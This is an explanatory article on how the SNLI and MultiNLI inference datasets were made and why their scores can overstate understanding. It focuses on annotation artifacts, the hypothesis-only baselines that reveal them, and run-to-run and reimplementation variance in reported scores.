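# Dataset artifacts and reimplementation variance in natural language inference: what scores on SNLI and MultiNLI measure

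## The SNLI and MultiNLI datasets and what it means to overfit them

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise (*entailment*), conflicts with it (*contradiction*), or does neither (*neutral*). Take the premise "Two dogs are running through a field." The hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment, because it must be true if the premise is. "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction, because the dogs cannot run and sit at once. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral, because it could well be true but the premise does not settle it. An older name for the task is recognizing textual entailment.

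Entailment here means what an ordinary reader would infer. Potts's handout for a Stanford course, *Natural Language Inference*, describes the task as commonsense reasoning over short steps, as opposed to strict logic. "Acme Corporation reported that its CEO resigned" therefore entails "Acme's CEO resigned", even though a company could report something false.

Researchers adopted NLI as a benchmark for language understanding because the task requires little else. A system has to handle word meaning, quantifiers, negation and tense, but it does not have to search a document or write an answer. From 2015, researchers ranked neural models mainly by their accuracy on two datasets, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) and the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference corpus (MultiNLI). The meaning of those rankings depends a good deal on how the two datasets were built.

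### How workers wrote SNLI

The earlier NLI datasets from the Recognizing Textual Entailment challenges had fewer than a thousand examples each, too few to train a neural network. For *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) built a larger one by paying about 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to write sentences. Each worker saw a caption from Flickr30k, a collection of about 160,000 captions for some 30,000 photographs, but did not see the photograph. The worker then wrote three new captions: one that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. The instructions used a caption about dogs in a field as their example.

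The old caption became the premise and each new one a hypothesis. Workers wrote each hypothesis to fit a given label, which keeps the three labels balanced but also means that a worker's habits in writing, say, false captions become associated with the label *contradiction*. Bowman and colleagues had seen a few cases of workers reusing one sentence for many prompts, and the project's help page warned against this.

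Using captions of a single photo also helps settle whether two sentences refer to the same thing. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences are about the same boat, which SNLI workers could assume because both describe one scene. Oddly, this convention also makes unrelated sentences contradictory. Potts gives the rule that two sentences are labeled a contradiction if they probably describe different photos, so a sentence about a Supreme Court appointment contradicts one about having a sandwich for lunch.

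Bowman and colleagues then had four more workers label about a tenth of the pairs, including every development and test pair. With the writer's own label, each of these pairs had five votes. A label with at least three votes became the *gold label*, the one treated as correct. All five votes agreed on 58.3% of the validated pairs, and the gold label matched the writer's on 91.2%. About 2% of pairs had no majority, and researchers leave these out of training and testing. Agreement was weakest on neutral pairs, with a Fleiss kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.60 against 0.77 for contradiction. More than 500,000 training pairs have only the writer's label.

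SNLI has 570,152 pairs, with 550,152 for training and 10,000 each for development and testing. Developers use the development set to choose settings and keep the test set for the final score. Each caption appears in only one of the three sets. Premises average 14.1 words and hypotheses 8.3. The test set has 9,824 pairs with a gold label, so one percentage point of accuracy is about 98 pairs.

Bowman and colleagues also reported the first scores. A classifier that used only word overlap, sentence length and similar measures reached 50.4% on the test set. Adding the words and word pairs of the two sentences raised this to 78.2%. Their best neural network, which read each sentence with an LSTM (a recurrent network that processes words in order and keeps a memory), reached 77.6%.

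### How MultiNLI changed the recipe

Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) argued in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* that SNLI was too narrow and left little room for improvement, because the best models were already within a few points of human accuracy. SNLI's photo captions describe concrete scenes, so words about time, belief and possibility rarely occur. Modal verbs such as "should" appear in under 1% of SNLI development pairs, compared with 28% in MultiNLI.

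MultiNLI's premises come from ten sources of American English, among them fiction, government documents, the magazine *Slate*, telephone conversations, travel guides and the 9/11 Commission's report. The rest of the procedure stayed close to SNLI's. A group of 387 workers, smaller than SNLI's, wrote one definitely correct, one possibly correct and one definitely incorrect sentence for each premise, using a prompt adapted to the genre. Four more workers labelled each development and test pair. Agreement was almost the same as for SNLI, with 58.2% of pairs unanimous and 1.8% without a majority.

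MultiNLI has 392,702 training pairs, 20,000 development pairs and 20,000 test pairs. Both the development and test sets have 2,000 pairs from each of ten genres, but only five of those genres appear in training. Test pairs from those five form the *matched* set, and test pairs from the other five form the *mismatched* set. Williams and colleagues kept the test labels private, so developers had to upload their predictions to Kaggle, a site that hosts machine learning competitions.

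The table gives the accuracies, in per cent, that Williams and colleagues reported for models trained and tested on the same dataset. The majority baseline is the accuracy from always giving the most frequent label.

| Model | SNLI | MultiNLI matched | MultiNLI mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority baseline | 34.3 | 36.5 | 35.6 |
| Sum of word vectors | 80.6 | 64.8 | 64.5 |
| Bidirectional LSTM encoder | 81.5 | 66.9 | 66.9 |
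| ESIM | 86.7 | 72.3 | 72.1 |

All three models scored about 15 points lower on MultiNLI than on SNLI. They did almost as well on the mismatched set, whose genres were absent from training, as on the matched set. Williams and colleagues expected a gap between the two sets to appear once models fitted the training genres better.

### The models that recur

*Sentence encoders* turn each sentence into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, without using the other sentence. A classifier then compares the two vectors, usually by taking both together with their difference and their element-by-element product. The best-known example is InferSent, which Alexis Conneau and colleagues introduced in 2017. It runs an LSTM over the sentence in both directions and keeps the largest value in each of 4,096 dimensions. Its 84.5% on SNLI was never the top score, but its vectors were useful for other language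 tasks.

The *decomposable attention model* (DAM) gives up on representing whole sentences. Parikh, Täckström and colleagues (2016), in *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference*, argued that matching up local pieces of the two sentences is often enough: "Bob is awake" follows from a sentence in which Bob "cannot sleep" because the two phrases align. The model works in three steps. In the first, *attend*, it scores every premise word $a_i$ against every hypothesis word $b_j$, using a small neural network $F$, and builds for each premise word a weighted mixture of the hypothesis words that match it:

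$$e_{ij} = F(a_i)^\top F(b_j), \qquad \beta_i = \sum_j \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(e_{ik})}\, b_j$$

It does the same in the other direction. In the *compare* step, a second network produces a comparison vector from each word and its mixture. In the *aggregate* step, the model adds up the comparison vectors and classifies the sums. The basic version ignores word order. It has about 380,000 parameters, roughly a tenth as many as its closest rivals, and reached 86.3% accuracy on SNLI. A variant with a little information about word order reached 86.8%.

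*ESIM*, the Enhanced Sequential Inference Model, keeps DAM's alignment step and restores word order. Chen, Ling and colleagues (2016), in *Enhanced LSTM for Natural Language Inference*, first run a bidirectional LSTM over each sentence, so that the vector $\bar{a}_i$ for a word reflects its context. The model aligns these vectors as DAM does, which gives a matching mixture $\tilde{a}_i$ for each word. It then joins four vectors into one, $[\bar{a}_i;\ \tilde{a}_i;\ \bar{a}_i-\tilde{a}_i;\ \bar{a}_i\odot\tilde{a}_i]$, where $\odot$ is element-by-element multiplication. Chen and colleagues hoped the difference and the product would sharpen signs of contradiction. A second bidirectional LSTM processes the result, and a classifier uses the averages and maxima of its output. ESIM reached 88.0% on SNLI, and 88.6% when combined with a version that follows the grammatical tree of each sentence.

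*Natural Language Inference over Interaction Space* (Gong, Luo and Zhang, 2017) introduces the Densely Interactive Inference Network (DIIN). The model represents each word by its vector, its characters, its part of speech and a flag for whether the word also appears in the other sentence. After further encoding, it multiplies every premise word vector element by element with every hypothesis word vector, which produces a three-dimensional grid with a vector of values for each pair of words. DenseNet, a type of network first built for recognising images, extracts features from the grid, and a final layer picks the label. DIIN reached 88.0% on SNLI, and 78.8% and 77.8% on the matched and mismatched sets of MultiNLI.

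*BERT*, a transformer that Google researchers released in 2018, differs from all of these in getting most of its training from unlabelled text. In a transformer, every word's representation draws directly on every other word's. BERT first learns to fill in hidden words in a very large body of text, and developers then *fine-tune* it by continuing its training on labelled pairs such as SNLI's, with premise and hypothesis joined into one input. Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, give the original MultiNLI results as 84.6% for the smaller BERT and 86.7% for the larger, some eight points above DIIN.

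### The accuracy race

The Stanford NLP Group's home page for the dataset, *The Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) Corpus*, has a running list of published results. The figures in the table below come from that list, except for the last row.

| Year | System | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Classifier on words and word pairs | 99.7 | 78.2 |
| 2016 | DAM | 89.5 | 86.3 |
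| 2016 | ESIM with tree model | 93.5 | 88.6 |
| 2017 | InferSent | 85.6 | 84.5 |
| 2017 | DIIN | 91.2 | 88.0 |
| 2018 | OpenAI's first GPT, fine-tuned | 96.6 | 89.9 |
| 2018 | DRCN, several models voting | 95.0 | 90.1 |
| 2019 | BERT-large with semantic roles | 95.7 | 91.3 |
| 2021 | EFL with RoBERTa-large | not listed | 93.1 |
| 2024 | UnitedSynT5 | not listed | 94.7 |

Accuracy rose quickly twice, with slower progress in between. Aligning the words of the two sentences raised it from about 78% to above 86% within a year. Over the next two years, dozens of new architectures raised single-model accuracy to just under 89%. Groups passed 89% by *ensembling*, or training several models and combining their predictions. Pretraining then made the ensembles unnecessary. The BERT-based model in *Explicit Contextual Semantics for Text Comprehension* (2018), which used labels for who did what to whom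 in each sentence, beat every ensemble on the list as a single model.

The highest published score on SNLI appears to be 94.7%, reported by Banerjee, Mahajan and colleagues in *First Train to Generate, then Generate to Train* (2024). They added machine-written pairs to the training data and fine-tuned a version of T5, Google's text-to-text model, which also scored 92.6% on MultiNLI. Few people still compete for the top score. According to Dikaios and colleagues, developers of recent large language models report scores on general reasoning tests instead, and NLI figures for such models are scarce. In one available comparison, from *When Informal Text Breaks NLI* (2026), GPT-4o-mini scored 87.9% on SNLI and 82.6% on MultiNLI without fine-tuning, while a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, scored 93.1% and 90.6%. GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2024, so its scores are weak evidence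 of how the strongest current systems would do.

A score above 89% on SNLI deserves some suspicion. Bowman and colleagues found that individual workers' votes matched the gold labels 89.0% of the time, and even that figure is inflated because each vote helped decide the gold label. The best models score higher, so they predict the majority vote better than a typical voter does. They may have averaged out individual carelessness, as a good reader would, but they may also have learned regularities in how the workers wrote, which a voter judging one pair at a time has no reason to use.

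### Three meanings of "overfit"

Researchers use the word *overfitting* for three different faults, all of which make a score look better than the ability behind it. A little notation keeps them apart. Let $A_{\text{train}}$ and $A_{\text{test}}$ be a model's accuracies on the training and test pairs. Let $A_{\text{recipe}}$ be its accuracy on an unlimited supply of new pairs, made by the same procedure from the same kind of source. Let $A_{\text{task}}$ be its accuracy on inference problems in general, whoever wrote them and however they did it. Then

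$$A_{\text{train}} - A_{\text{task}} = (A_{\text{train}} - A_{\text{test}}) + (A_{\text{test}} - A_{\text{recipe}}) + (A_{\text{recipe}} - A_{\text{task}})$$

Each bracket corresponds to one meaning of "overfit". The last quantity, $A_{\text{task}}$, is the least well defined because nobody has a list of all the inferences that ought to count. Experimenters can only approximate it with test data made in some other way.

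**Fitting the training sample** is the textbook meaning of overfitting, and it corresponds to the gap $A_{\text{train}} - A_{\text{test}}$. Bowman and colleagues' classifier on words and word pairs got 99.7% of its training pairs right and 78.2% of the test pairs. It had learned word combinations that happened to go with a label in the training data but not in the test data. A held-out test set exposes this fault well because chance patterns in one sample do not recur in another. A model with a wider gap can still be more accurate on new pairs. The fine-tuned GPT has a gap of 6.7 points and DAM has one of 3.2, but GPT scores 3.6 points higher on new SNLI pairs.

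**Tuning to a reused test set** is the problem that $A_{\text{test}} - A_{\text{recipe}}$ measures. A test score is a fair estimate only if nobody has used the test set to choose the model. Individual groups mostly follow this rule. Parikh and colleagues kept the training checkpoint that did best on the development set, and Gong and colleagues chose their settings by development accuracy. But the SNLI test labels are public, and the field has compared dozens of systems on the same 9,824 pairs and built on the ideas that scored highest.

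At 88% accuracy, a score on the SNLI test set has a standard error of about 0.33 points, because the sampled pairs may be easier or harder than average. If twenty models had the same true accuracy and made independent errors, the highest score among them would be about 0.6 points too high on average. Real models make many of the same errors, so the true effect is probably smaller. Only newly collected pairs could reveal this bias, because the old test set is its source. MultiNLI is better protected because its test labels are private and Kaggle allowed each team two submissions a day.

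**Learning the dataset instead of the task** is the fault that $A_{\text{recipe}} - A_{\text{task}}$ measures. The model learns a pattern that holds in both the training and test data but would fail on inference problems from elsewhere. Bowman and colleagues found an innocent example when they trained their classifier on only 100 pairs. One of its strongest rules linked "playing" in the premise to "outside" in the hypothesis as a sign of entailment, because most of the photographs show outdoor scenes. The rule raises accuracy on Flickr captions, but being outside is not part of what "playing" means.

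Other patterns, called *annotation artifacts*, come from the way people wrote the dataset and predict the label without the intended reasoning. Williams and colleagues noticed that 48% of the MultiNLI development pairs containing negation were contradictions, compared with about a third of pairs overall, and suspected that their baseline models were exploiting this. Potts uses negation to show why artifacts are hard to define. People naturally contradict a statement by denying it, so the correlation has a sound linguistic reason. It is still an artifact by his definition, because one could build a dataset in which negation goes with the other labels without confusing human readers.

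Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found enough of these patterns for a classifier to guess many labels from the hypothesis alone. They also point out that artifacts can exist even when every pair has the right label, because the dataset as a whole can lean towards certain kinds of contradiction or neutral sentence. Checking labels, as the five-vote procedure does, therefore does not remove artifacts.

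A held-out test set does not reveal this fault. Bowman and colleagues and Williams and colleagues split their data so that no premise appears in two sets, which keeps a model from benefiting from memorized premises. But neither group describes splitting by worker, and the instructions were the same for the training and test data, so a writing habit that affects the training hypotheses affects the test hypotheses in the same proportion. A larger test set would only measure $A_{\text{recipe}}$ more precisely.

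MultiNLI's mismatched set does not solve the problem either, because it changes the source of the premises but almost nothing about how the hypotheses were written. The near-equal scores on the matched and mismatched sets are evidence that models carry over to new genres of premise, but the scores would also be close if the models had learned the workers' habits.

The first sign of trouble came in 2015, when Bowman and colleagues tested their SNLI-trained LSTM on SICK, an older NLI dataset constructed differently, and it scored 46.7%. The same network scored 71.3% after training on SICK's own few thousand pairs. The SNLI model labelled more neutral pairs as contradictions than as neutral, which Bowman and colleagues attributed to possible differences in how the two projects had presented the task to workers. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) surveys NLI results and reports that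 fine-tuned models generally reach human levels on held-out data of the same kind but still fall well short of people on inference across domains. Most of the evidence against SNLI and MultiNLI scores concerns inference across domains.

Run-to-run variance is a separate problem from dataset artifacts. Two runs of identical code can end at different accuracies because the random seed sets the initial weights and the order of the examples. This can happen on a dataset with no artifacts, and a model that relies entirely on a shortcut might score the same on every run. Bowman and colleagues saw their LSTM's accuracy move by up to 0.5 points between successive checks near the end of training. Most entries in the Stanford list still give only one number. *Simple and Effective Text Matching with Richer Alignment Features* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) is an exception, reporting an average of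 88.9% over ten runs with a standard deviation of 0.1.

Reimplementing a model can change its score by much more than that, usually downwards. Williams and colleagues' reimplementation of ESIM for the MultiNLI baselines scored 86.7% on SNLI, 1.3 points below the 88.0% that Chen and colleagues had reported. That gap is larger than the 0.9 points between ESIM's published score and that of the best single model in Yang and colleagues' comparison.

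## Classifiers that see only the hypothesis

The label of a hypothesis depends on its premise. "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment if the premise describes two dogs running through a field, and a contradiction if the premise describes a cat asleep on a kitchen floor. A person who saw only the hypotheses should therefore do no better than chance, which is about a third on SNLI because its three labels are about equally common.

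Researchers test directly for annotation artifacts by training a classifier on the hypotheses and their labels, without the premises, and measuring how far its accuracy exceeds the majority baseline. They call such a classifier a *hypothesis-only baseline*.

### The experiments

Leonid Keselman seems to have run this test first, in a 2016 project for Potts's Stanford course. Potts credits him with observing that hypothesis-only models are strong on SNLI. The project remained unpublished, and three groups reported the same effect in 2018. One of them, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), acknowledged the project as an independent discovery in a footnote to *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*.

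Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and pairs of adjacent words, on SNLI's hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of the test set correctly, against a majority baseline of 34.3%. On MultiNLI it reached 53.9% on the matched set and 52.3% on the mismatched set, where the majority baselines are about 35%. A logistic regression and a version of DAM without the premise gave similar results.

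Poliak and colleagues took InferSent, a sentence encoder built on a bidirectional LSTM, and removed the half that processes the premise. The remaining half scored 69.0% on the SNLI test set. The MultiNLI test labels are private, so they used the development sets and got 55.5% (matched) and 55.2% (mismatched).

*Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data* (Tsuchiya, 2018) uses the simplest model of the three, Naive Bayes. For each label, the model multiplies the label's overall frequency by the probability of each hypothesis word under that label, then picks the label with the highest product. It scored 63.3% on SNLI. It recovered 68% of the entailments and 61% of both the neutral pairs and the contradictions, so no single label accounts for the result. On SICK, an older and smaller NLI dataset, the same model labeled 4,919 of the 4,927 test pairs neutral and scored 56.7%, exactly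 the majority baseline.

Later groups got similar scores with their own code. *Investigating Biases in Textual Entailment Datasets* (2019) reports 64% on SNLI and 51% on MultiNLI. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *HypoNLI*, reran fastText and got 67.2% on SNLI. In a 2020 course notebook, Potts trained a logistic regression on the individual words of the hypothesis and got 65.3% on the SNLI development set.

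| Hypothesis-only classifier | SNLI | MultiNLI matched | MultiNLI mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority baseline | 34.3 | 35.4 | 35.2 |
| Naive Bayes on words (Tsuchiya) | 63.3 | not run | not run |
| Logistic regression on words (Potts) | 65.3 (dev) | not run | not run |
| fastText (Gururangan and colleagues) | 67.0 | 53.9 | 52.3 |
| Bidirectional LSTM (Poliak and colleagues) | 69.0 | 55.5 (dev) | 55.2 (dev) |

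The SNLI scores are within six points of one another, although the models range from counting words to a large recurrent network, so most of the signal is in individual words and short phrases. On MultiNLI, a pretrained model scores noticeably higher than the simpler ones. *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection* (Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues, 2020) reports 62.0% for RoBERTa given only the hypothesis. A hypothesis-only score therefore depends on the classifier and sets only a lower limit on how much the hypotheses reveal about the labels.

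Given only the hypothesis, fastText beat the 2015 SNLI classifier based on word overlap and length by more than 16 points. The stronger 2015 classifier, which scored 78.2%, had a feature for every word and word pair in the hypothesis, so Bowman and colleagues had already included the hypothesis-only signal without isolating it. In Potts's notebook, a recurrent network that encoded both sentences scored 68.5% on the development set, slightly less than the 69.2% that Poliak and colleagues' network scored there from hypotheses alone.

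Poliak and colleagues therefore argued that papers on SNLI and MultiNLI should report a hypothesis-only version of each model as a baseline. DAM's published 86.3% on SNLI is 52 points above the majority baseline and 19 points above fastText. The 19-point gap is a better measure of what DAM gained from having the premise, although it does not show how DAM reached its answers.

### What 67% implies

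An accuracy of 67% does not mean that two thirds of the hypotheses reveal their label, because guessing is right some of the time. Suppose that a fraction $x$ of the hypotheses reveal the label completely and the others contain no clue. The classifier gets all of the revealing ones right and a third of the others:

$$x + \frac{1-x}{3} = 0.67 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = \frac{0.67 - 0.333}{0.667} \approx 0.5$$

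On this reckoning, about half of SNLI's labels can be read off the hypothesis. The same sum for MultiNLI's matched set gives about 31%.

The calculation assumes that each hypothesis either settles its label or contains no clue at all, but real clues vary in strength. The test score would be the same if no hypothesis settled its label but the best guess for each one was right 67% of the time. The figure of one half is best understood as accuracy rescaled so that guessing counts as 0 and perfect prediction as 1.

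If the hypothesis reveals half of the labels, about a quarter of fastText's correct answers are lucky guesses, so the Easy subset that Gururangan and colleagues built from those answers would include many examples with no clue to the label.

### Measuring how much a word gives away

To find which words carry the signal, Poliak and colleagues computed the probability of a label $l$ given that a word $w$ occurs in the hypothesis:

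$$p(l \mid w) = \frac{\text{count}(w, l)}{\text{count}(w)}$$

When the three labels are equally common, each label has a probability of about 0.33 given an uninformative word, and one label has a probability of 1 given a word that predicts it perfectly.

Gururangan and colleagues used *pointwise mutual information* (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were independent:

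$$\text{PMI}(w, l) = \log \frac{p(w, l)}{p(w)\,p(l)} = \log \frac{p(l \mid w)}{p(l)}$$

PMI is the logarithm of the give-away probability divided by the label's overall frequency. A PMI of 0 means that the word does not change the probability of the label. With three balanced labels and natural logarithms, the highest possible value is $\log 3$, or about 1.10.

For example, Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues report that "no" occurs 461 times in hypotheses in a sample of 8,500 training pairs from MultiNLI, and 407 of those occurrences are in contradictions. If the word were unrelated to the label, about 154 would be. The give-away probability is $407/461 = 0.88$, and the PMI is $\log(0.88/0.33) \approx 0.97$.

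Raw values like these are unreliable for rare words. A word that occurs five times, always in contradictions, has a give-away probability of 1 and the maximum PMI of 1.10, which puts it above "no". Poliak and colleagues listed only words that occur at least five times and ranked them by frequency. Gururangan and colleagues used *add-100 smoothing*, which adds 100 to the count of every word under every label before computing the probabilities. This lowers the rare word's give-away probability to $105/305 = 0.34$ and its PMI to 0.03, far below the smoothed values for "no", which are $507/761 = 0.67$ and 0.69.

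Adding 100 to each count changes PMI a lot in a sample of 8,500 pairs but only a little in the full SNLI training set, where "sleeping", for instance, occurs in 3.2% of contradictions, or roughly 5,900 hypotheses. Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues report a PMI of 0.931 for "no", which is close to what adding 10 would give.

A single word adds little to overall accuracy. A rule that answers "contradiction" whenever "no" appears would get 407 of the 461 cases right, about 250 more than guessing would, which is 3% of the sample. Gururangan and colleagues point out that even their most informative words are infrequent, so a classifier needs many of them to reach 67%. Liu and colleagues collected words and phrases of up to three words, allowing gaps, that appeared with one label more than half the time. A classifier given only these patterns scored 64.4% on SNLI, close to fastText, and one restricted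 to single words scored 60.2%.

The table lists the single words that Liu and colleagues found to be most strongly associated with a label, among words that appear in at least 500 SNLI or 200 MultiNLI training hypotheses. It also shows the percentage of hypotheses containing each word that have that label.

| Label | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | outdoors 78.8, sport 75.1, instrument 74.4 | Several 54.7, Yes 54.4, various 53.7 |
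| Neutral | vacation 91.0, winning 89.9, favorite 88.7 | addition 69.6, also 68.6, locals 65.7 |
| Contradiction | Nobody 99.7, No 95.8, cats 93.4 | None 85.4, refused 80.5, never 79.0 |

Individual words in MultiNLI's hypotheses are less predictive of every label than those in SNLI's, which fits MultiNLI's lower hypothesis-only scores. Poliak and colleagues suggest that mixing several genres reduces such biases but does not remove them.

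### How the workers produced the clues

The word lists suggest which methods the workers used to write sentences quickly. Gururangan and colleagues illustrate several with one SNLI premise, "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock."

The easiest way to write an entailment is to say less than the premise does. The worker in this example wrote that there are at least three people on the dock, which drops the sexes and makes the number approximate. Elsewhere, "dog" became "animal", "guitar" became "instrument" and "beach" became "outdoors". Words such as "some", "various", "human" and "person" are associated with entailment for the same reason.

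A neutral sentence needs a detail that is plausible but absent from the premise. Workers often supplied a purpose or a cause, as in "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family." The word "because" is therefore a sign of a neutral pair. Others added an adjective such as "tall" or "sad", or a superlative such as "favorite".

Many workers wrote contradictions by negating something, as in "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." Poliak and colleagues counted 52 occurrences of "Nobody", all in contradictions.

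Other workers wrote contradictions by replacing the scene. Most Flickr captions describe an activity that a sleeping person would not be doing, so "The man is sleeping" contradicts almost any of them. Poliak and colleagues counted 108 occurrences of "sleeping", 88% of them in contradictions, and the share was higher still for "asleep" and "sleeps". "Naked" similarly contradicts any caption that mentions clothes. "Cat" is also a strong sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the photographs show dogs.

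Liu and colleagues also list some odder phrases. Hypotheses containing "tall human" are labelled neutral 99.7% of the time, and those containing "in this picture" are labelled entailment 96.4% of the time. Each phrase appears in at least 500 training hypotheses. Few people would choose the words "tall human" unprompted, so a few prolific workers may have used these phrases repeatedly, although Liu and colleagues did not trace them to individuals.

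The instructions may have suggested some of these habits. All SNLI workers saw the same worked example about two dogs running through a field. Its entailment, "There are animals outdoors", contains two of SNLI's strongest entailment words and doesn't say how many animals there are. The neutral sentence adds a purpose, catching a stick. The contradiction replaces running with sitting, much as contradictions that use "sleeping" replace one activity with another. Gururangan and colleagues think the example probably primed the workers. Nobody tested this by giving one group a different example, and priming cannot be the whole explanation, because negation is a strong clue to contradiction and the example contains none.

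The habits also affected length. In SNLI, the median neutral hypothesis has 9 words and punctuation marks, while 60% of entailments have 7 or fewer. About half of the hypotheses with 12 or more are neutral, and about half of those with 5 or fewer are entailments. This is consistent with workers making entailments by deleting words from the premise and neutral sentences by adding a detail. Length is a weaker clue in MultiNLI. For 8.8% of SNLI's entailed hypotheses, every word also occurs in the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. A hypothesis-only classifier can use length, but its score does not reflect overlap or any other artifact that depends on both sentences.

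### Whether writing to a label is the cause

Poliak and colleagues tested their hypothesis-only network on ten datasets, which they grouped by how the hypotheses were produced. In *elicited* datasets, people wrote a hypothesis for a given label. In *judged* datasets, a program or rule paired the sentences and people then labelled the pairs. In *recast* datasets, a program converted material from another language task into premise-hypothesis pairs. If writing hypotheses for a given label causes artifacts, the network should do well on the elicited datasets and poorly on the others.

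The table lists all ten by size. The scores are test accuracies, except the majority and hypothesis-only figures for MultiNLI, which are for the matched development set. The last column gives the best full-model result that Poliak and colleagues could find.

| Dataset | How the hypotheses came about | Pairs | Majority | Hypothesis only | Best published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | Recast: a candidate noun replaces a pronoun | 3,400 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 49.5 |
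| ADD-1 | Judged: a rule adds or removes an adjective | 5,000 | 85.3 | 85.3 | 92.2 |
| SICK | Judged: rules rewrite captions | 10,000 | 56.9 | 56.9 | 84.6 |
| MPE | Judged: simplified captions, four premises each | 10,000 | 42.4 | 42.4 | 56.3 |
| SciTail | Judged: answers to school science questions | 25,000 | 60.0 | 66.6 | 77.3 |
| JOCI | Judged: a program generates likely facts | 30,000 | 57.3 | 62.6 | none |
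| FN+ | Recast: a program swaps a word | 150,000 | 57.5 | 61.1 | 80.5 |
| SPR | Recast: templates about people and things in events | 150,000 | 65.4 | 86.6 | 80.6 |
| MultiNLI | Elicited | 425,000 | 35.5 | 55.5 | 80.6 |
| SNLI | Elicited | 550,000 | 34.3 | 69.0 | 89.3 |

The baseline beat the majority label on six of the ten datasets. Its accuracy was double the majority label's on SNLI and more than 50% higher on MultiNLI, which supports the idea that the artifacts come from how people wrote the hypotheses. But dataset size could also explain the results. The four datasets with no gain are the four smallest, all under 25,000 pairs, so the network may have had too few examples to learn from.

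A hypothesis-only classifier can fail even when the hypotheses contain enough information to give the answer, as DPR shows. Its hypotheses are full sentences, such as "People raise dogs because dogs are obedient", that repeat the premise almost intact. The network still did no better than the majority label, and neither did the best full model. SICK's result is also weak evidence of a clean dataset, because SICK has only 4,500 training pairs. Gururangan and colleagues cite earlier work in which negation, word overlap and similar features predicted SICK's labels well.

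SPR comes from a project in which people judged the properties of the participants in an event, such as whether each was aware of it or changed by it. A template turns each judgment into a hypothesis. Nobody wrote these hypotheses to fit a label, yet the hypothesis-only network beat the best published system by six points and removed 61% of the majority baseline's errors, compared with 53% on SNLI. A model can often label a hypothesis from the meaning of its noun, since "Experts were sentient" is true and "The campaign was sentient" is false whatever the premise. The network failed on phrases such as "Some" or "Each side", which don't show what kind of thing the participant is. Its gain over the majority baseline was largest on properties such as awareness (88.7% against 59.9%) and almost zero on whether something moved.

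The 80.6% record that the network beat was also weak, since it was the recast dataset's original baseline and nobody had improved on it.

Poliak and colleagues treat this as a different kind of bias from the one that words create in SNLI, because knowing that experts are sentient is part of understanding language. They still hold that an interesting inference should depend on both the premise and the hypothesis. This is consistent with older definitions of the task, including one they cite in which a premise entails a hypothesis only if it makes the hypothesis more probable. That definition excludes facts that everyone knows, such as "Paris is the capital of France".

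Each FN+ hypothesis is a copy of the premise with one word changed. For the non-entailed pairs, a program inserted a word that people had judged not to be a paraphrase, which sometimes made the sentence ungrammatical, as in "That is the way the system creations". Poliak and colleagues checked 200 hypotheses by hand. Of the 50 that the network had correctly classified as entailed, 88% were grammatical, compared with only 20% of the 50 that it had correctly classified as not entailed. As in SNLI, the label came before the text and the method of producing one kind of example left a clue to its label, though in FN+ the clue came from a program instead of from workers.

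Existing datasets differ in size, subject and source as well as in the writing task, so comparing them cannot isolate the task's effect. Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues collected new datasets of 8,500 pairs each, using Wikipedia premises and one pool of 19 professional annotators, and changed only the task. For one dataset, annotators followed MultiNLI's procedure. For the others, they read a whole paragraph, edited a copy of the premise, or edited a similar sentence from elsewhere. The table gives RoBERTa's accuracy on each dataset's validation set.

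| Task given to the annotators | Hypothesis only | Both sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Write three sentences, as for MultiNLI | 57.9 | 84.8 |
| The same, with a paragraph as premise | 48.3 | 78.3 |
| Edit a similar sentence | 45.1 | 82.5 |
| Edit a copy of the premise | 40.4 | 82.9 |

Editing the premise removed most of the hypothesis-only signal but lowered the full model's score by only two points, so noisier labels cannot explain the drop in signal. Negation also disappeared from the list of words that best predict the label. In the MultiNLI-style data, 231 of the 255 uses of "never" were in contradictions, even though the researchers regularly gave annotators feedback to discourage them from falling into patterns. The validation sets have as few as 300 pairs, so a score could easily be off by three points, but a 17-point gap is far too large to be chance. It is the best evidence that most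 of the clues come from having annotators write in a blank text box.

Vania, Chen and Bowman (2020), in *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*, had workers label automatically paired sentences instead of writing hypotheses. The pairs were either similar sentences from news text or Wikipedia, or an English sentence and a machine translation of its foreign counterpart. Hypothesis-only RoBERTa models did no better than the majority label on any of these datasets. This is limited evidence that the method avoids artifacts, because the training sets had about 6,000 pairs, the test sets had fewer than 250, and hypothesis-only models also performed at chance on one of the two comparison datasets that workers did write.

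The automatic method also had its own artifact. In the paired news sentences, premise and hypothesis shared 47% of their distinct words when the label was entailment and about 22% otherwise, a much wider gap than in the written data. A hypothesis-only test cannot detect this gap. Vania and colleagues considered generating pairs with GPT-3 instead, but warned that this might add a hard-to-diagnose bias.

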